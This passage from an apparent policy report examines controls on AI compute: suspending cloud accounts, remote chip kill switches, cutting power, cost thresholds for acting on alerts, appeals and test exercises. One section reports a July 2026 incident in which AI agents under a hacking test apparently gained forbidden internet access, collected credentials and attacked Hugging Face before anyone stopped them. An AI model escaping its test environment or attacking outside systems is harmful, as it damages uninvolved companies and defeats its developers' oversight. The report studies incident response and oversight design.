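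| Disable chips | Minutes, if the chip is online and built for it | Only if the mechanism allows it | Everyone using the machine; a flaw could stop other owners' chips | No US law requires it | Public authority, or the vendor under a contract |
| Cut power | Minutes | Power can return quickly, but lost work may not | Every tenant in the building, and perhaps the grid | Utility's approved terms, emergency powers or court order | Public authority or grid operator |

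The order reflects how much each action usually harms innocent people, and it may differ in a particular case. For example, blocking one outside address does less harm than suspending an account, but blocking a data centre's only connection does much more.

A customer that is refused new supply still has the chips it already bought. In the Megaspeed case, a government timeline in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) shows that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records. Officials carried out an on-site check in 2025 and interviewed the company's chief executive, and a criminal investigation followed. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The United States added the company to its trade blacklist only in November 2026, according to the Romanian news report *Cum a avut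 acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. For about 17 months, Nvidia's refusal did not bind other American suppliers, and neither the refusal nor the blacklisting switched off the chips Megaspeed already had.

The most severe controls should require a public authority or a contract signed in advance, because they hurt people who are not under suspicion. Cutting power to a shared data centre stops every tenant, not only the one that caused the alert. The Virginia disconnections show that a sudden loss of load can also disturb the grid. A utility usually has a duty to serve, and its terms typically let it disconnect customers for unpaid bills, danger or grid emergencies, but don't cover unlicensed training. A court or agency can weigh these interests, and the people affected can challenge its decision.

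Agreeing on shutdown terms in a contract is fairer than shutting a customer down without warning, because the customer can prepare. Many utilities already charge large customers less in return for the right to interrupt their supply. A data centre's contract could likewise specify which findings would lead to a shutdown, how much notice the customer would get and who would pay for a mistake.

Public authorities can also act too broadly. US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline for 18 days in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Anthropic then restored it with a single filter that blocked one technique for finding software flaws. If that filter was enough, most users lost access for 18 days because of a technique they were not using.

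### The dispute over disabling chips

A vendor could disable a chip by sending it a command to stop, but a smuggler can avoid this by keeping the chip offline. Alternatively, the chip could require a signed licence that expires after a set period, such as 90 days, and stop working if nobody renews it. Staying offline would then not help the smuggler, unless they could forge a renewal and install it by hand.

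Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require chips to have a valid licence to operate, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. The article cites a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that rated network-based location checks the most effective and economical kind. But these checks send an alert only after a chip has moved, and they cannot switch the chip off.

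Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'*. He was responding to Chinese regulators, who had summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Reber wants security to rely on layered safeguards, independent testing and the user's consent.

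A licence scheme with a published design, independent tests and the buyer's agreement would answer Reber's objection to secret mechanisms, but not the objection that one fault could stop many honest owners' chips at once. If a failed renewal stopped the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence monitors, 48 hours of lost computing time would be worth $14.4 million at $3 per chip-hour. An attacker who could block renewals could cause the same loss.

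According to *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column (Sharma, 2026), there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation, so neither side can argue from experience.

Remote disabling is unnecessary for most rented chips, because the cloud operator can suspend the account. It would be most useful for smuggled chips in a country where no operator, utility or court will cooperate. If Congress wants remote disabling for that purpose, it could limit it to exported chips and require more than one organisation to approve each shutdown. Automatic expiry would need a separate safeguard, such as a grace period long enough for an honest owner to recover from a failed renewal.

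### The cost of a wrong suspension

Suppose that a cloud operator suspends a customer's 1,000 accelerators for 48 hours, and the customer turns out to be innocent. At $3 per chip-hour:

- lost rent = 1,000 × 48 × $3 = $144,000

The full cost is higher because a developer also loses two days of training, and a company that serves a model to the public may lose customers.

Waiting is costly if the suspicion is correct. Assume that in another 48 hours an AI agent on these machines would do $500,000 of damage to other companies. A front company that is training a model would do much less harm in that time, say $20,000, because two days are only about 2 per cent of a 90-day run. Counting only rent as the cost of a mistake, the expected losses are:

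| | 10% confidence | 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend now: loss if the customer is innocent | $129,600 | $57,600 |
| Wait: harm if an agent is attacking | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Wait: harm if it is a front company | $2,000 | $12,000 |

At 10 per cent confidence, waiting is cheaper in both cases. At 60 per cent, the operator should suspend the suspected attacker but still wait with the front company. The confidence at which the two choices cost the same is:

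confidence needed = cost of a mistake ÷ (cost of a mistake + harm prevented)

This gives a threshold of 22 per cent for the attack (144,000 ÷ 644,000) and 88 per cent for the front company (144,000 ÷ 164,000). In the earlier example of combined records, two independent flags were correct 24 per cent of the time and three were correct 85 per cent of the time. Two flags would therefore barely justify suspending the suspected attacker, and even three would not quite justify suspending the front company.

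A shorter suspension gives the operator time to check, but it does not lower these thresholds if both kinds of loss build up at a steady rate. A narrower control lowers them, so if blocking the machines' outgoing traffic would stop the attack and cost an innocent customer $5,000, the operator would need only 1 per cent confidence to act.

The formula is easy to abuse. If someone claims that waiting could cause $100 million of damage, the threshold for suspension falls to 0.14 per cent, which almost any flag would meet. The clearinghouse should therefore set a range of harm for each type of threat in advance, so that nobody has to invent a figure during an emergency.

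### Evidence and appeals

One flag is enough to justify asking the customer about it. An unsatisfactory answer, or a failed location check without a good explanation, justifies an inspection. A vendor could refuse to sell the customer more chips if the customer rejects the inspection or if a second company independently finds evidence of a violation.

The evidence a cloud operator needs before suspending a customer depends on the threat. For an attack in progress, logs that connect the customer's machines to the victim should be enough. For a suspected front company, the operator should have ownership documents checked against another source, unless the law already forbids serving that customer. A network operator should identify the harmful connection and block only that one if it can. Before anyone disables chips or cuts power, a court or agency should find that a violation has occurred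 and that no milder control would stop it. The only exception should be an emergency that threatens lives or the grid.

The operator should tell a suspended customer which rule it may have broken, what facts it can disclose and whom to contact. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. If the reviewer decides within 12 hours instead of 48, the lost rent in the example falls from $144,000 to $36,000. The suspension should end after 48 hours unless a second manager renews it and states why, or a legal order requires it to continue. The operator should preserve the customer's files during the suspension so that an innocent customer can resume work.

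If the evidence is classified, an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine it on the customer's behalf. The customer could then appeal to a court or arbitrator. An insurance fund paid for by the clearinghouse's members could refund the rent after an honest mistake, since an operator that had to pay the whole refund itself might never act on another company's alert. A government blacklist needs its own appeal, because a cloud operator's reviewer has no power to remove a company from it. A company on the Entity List, for example, can ask an interagency committee to remove it.

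### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | No sign of the attack yet | An alert leads staff to the test; they decide it need not stop |
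| 5–7 July | No sign yet | Agents have taken over an internal software service; staff rebuild it and resume testing |
| 8–10 July | No sign yet | Agents reach the internet and collect exposed passwords and keys, but OpenAI does not realise it |
| 11–13 July | An intruder has broken in; staff contain the attack | OpenAI does not know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 July | An autonomous AI system carried out the attack, owner unknown; the company announces this and says it has told law enforcement | The public announcement |
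| 17 July | OpenAI is asking whether the attack affected its data | It asks as a customer, not as a suspect |
| 19 July | The attacker's owner is still unknown | A new alert leads staff to the test, and they begin to stop it |
| 20 July | Its evidence matches OpenAI's | Its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms the source publicly | It announces its responsibility |

The match on 20 July happened almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face also found an OpenAI server name and an outside account that the agents had used.

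Some published details conflict. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI talk, dates the customer enquiry to 16 July. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that the companies first discussed the attack around 20 July, which may leave out that enquiry. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had announced the attack three days earlier, and OpenAI connected the two only after the companies compared evidence.

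A shared channel could most easily have shortened the period from 17 to 20 July. If Hugging Face had already found the server name or the outside account, a clearinghouse could have asked AI developers and cloud operators to search for them. OpenAI might then have found the match up to three days earlier and stopped the test before 19 July, when agents gained control of more of its systems. The reports do not give the date when Hugging Face found these clues, so the time saved could have been shorter.

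A channel would have helped less before the attack. An OpenAI team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access as early as 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI still had two weeks to stop the test. On 6 July it reported a software flaw to the affected vendor, so it could share technical evidence quickly. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how the agents were communicating, so they could hardly have warned another company about it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have led to a faster response.

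Law enforcement had received a report before OpenAI identified itself, but no published account shows that officials passed clues to AI developers. Gold Eagle opened the day after the attack ended, and its remit would not have included searching for an unknown attacker anyway.

The case also shows why an operator should be careful about whom it suspends. The agents used an application on Modal, a cloud service, as a base for the attack. A Modal customer had left the application unsecured, but Modal's own systems were not compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Modal could have isolated the application and told its owner, who was another victim. Suspending everything the customer ran would have caused more harm and might not have stopped any more of the attack.

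### Testing the arrangement

The electricity industry practises for emergencies with GridEx, a simulated cyber and physical attack that E-ISAC has run every two years since 2011. More than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part in 2023. GridEx's public reports mostly describe participation and lessons learned, so they do not show how quickly utilities identify an attack or how often they choose the wrong response.

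A compute exercise could measure both. It might start on a Saturday, as the Hugging Face attack did, with each company holding one clue. Organisers would record when someone noticed each clue, when the companies matched the clues and which control each company chose. They should also test the tools companies would use to investigate. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It had to switch to a model on its own machines, and an exercise could have revealed the need to set one up in advance.

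Planted reports test staff without their knowledge. In an investigation published in 2016, the US Government Accountability Office had fictitious companies apply for licences to buy radioactive material. One of three attempts succeeded, and the investigators then secured enough separate purchase commitments to add up to a more dangerous quantity. A compute clearinghouse could plant a fictitious front company that splits a rental among several operators. A supervisor outside the team should know which reports are tests and stop anyone from suspending a real customer because of a test.

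A small number of tests gives only a rough result. If staff handle 18 of 20 planted reports correctly, their measured success rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 per cent. Some of the planted reports also need to have innocent explanations, or staff could get a perfect score by treating every report as a violation.

Response time should be measured from the first sign in any company's records. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from its credential store. Measured from an earlier alert on 27 June, the response took 22 days. The clearinghouse should publish the typical response time and the slowest cases, with separate figures for detection, matching and the final decision.

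The clearinghouse should also publish the share of alerts that turn out to be false, without counting unresolved alerts as successes. Suppose investigators confirm 10 of 50 alerts, find innocent explanations for 25 and cannot resolve the other 15. The true share of false alerts is between 50 and 80 per cent. Staff could lower this figure by sending only the most obvious alerts, so the clearinghouse should publish it alongside the share of planted violations that staff missed. It should also report how many innocent customers companies suspended and what the suspensions cost, because even a few false alerts could do serious damage if companies respond too harshly.
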